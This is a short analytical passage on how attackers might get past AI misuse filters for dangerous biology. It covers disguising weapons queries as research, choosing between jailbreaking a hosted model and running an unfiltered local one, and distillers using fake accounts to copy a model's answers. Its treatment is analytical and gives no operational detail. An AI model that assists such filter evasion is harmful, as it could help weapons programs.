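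There is much less evidence about attackers. Anthropic says that sophisticated ones disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programs. The assessment supports the claim that such groups exist but doesn't show how often they try to get past AI filters. Companies can study attempts on their own models, but they can't see what someone does after switching to a model on a private computer. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that a filter has deterred people or that they have gone elsewhere.

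Whether an attacker jailbreaks a hosted model or downloads one without filters probably depends on how much more capable the hosted model is. An attacker has little reason to spend hours on a jailbreak if a downloadable model can do the job, and may accept somewhat worse answers in return for privacy. Jailbreaking becomes worthwhile when only the hosted model is good enough, so the people who still try to evade a strong filter may be unusually capable or ambitious.

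Distillers use fake accounts to get past a hosted model's checks and train their own model on its answers. They can then release that model without adequate safeguards. The company's filters matter because its model is more capable than unfiltered ones, and fake accounts can shrink that lead even if nobody uses them to ask a forbidden question.
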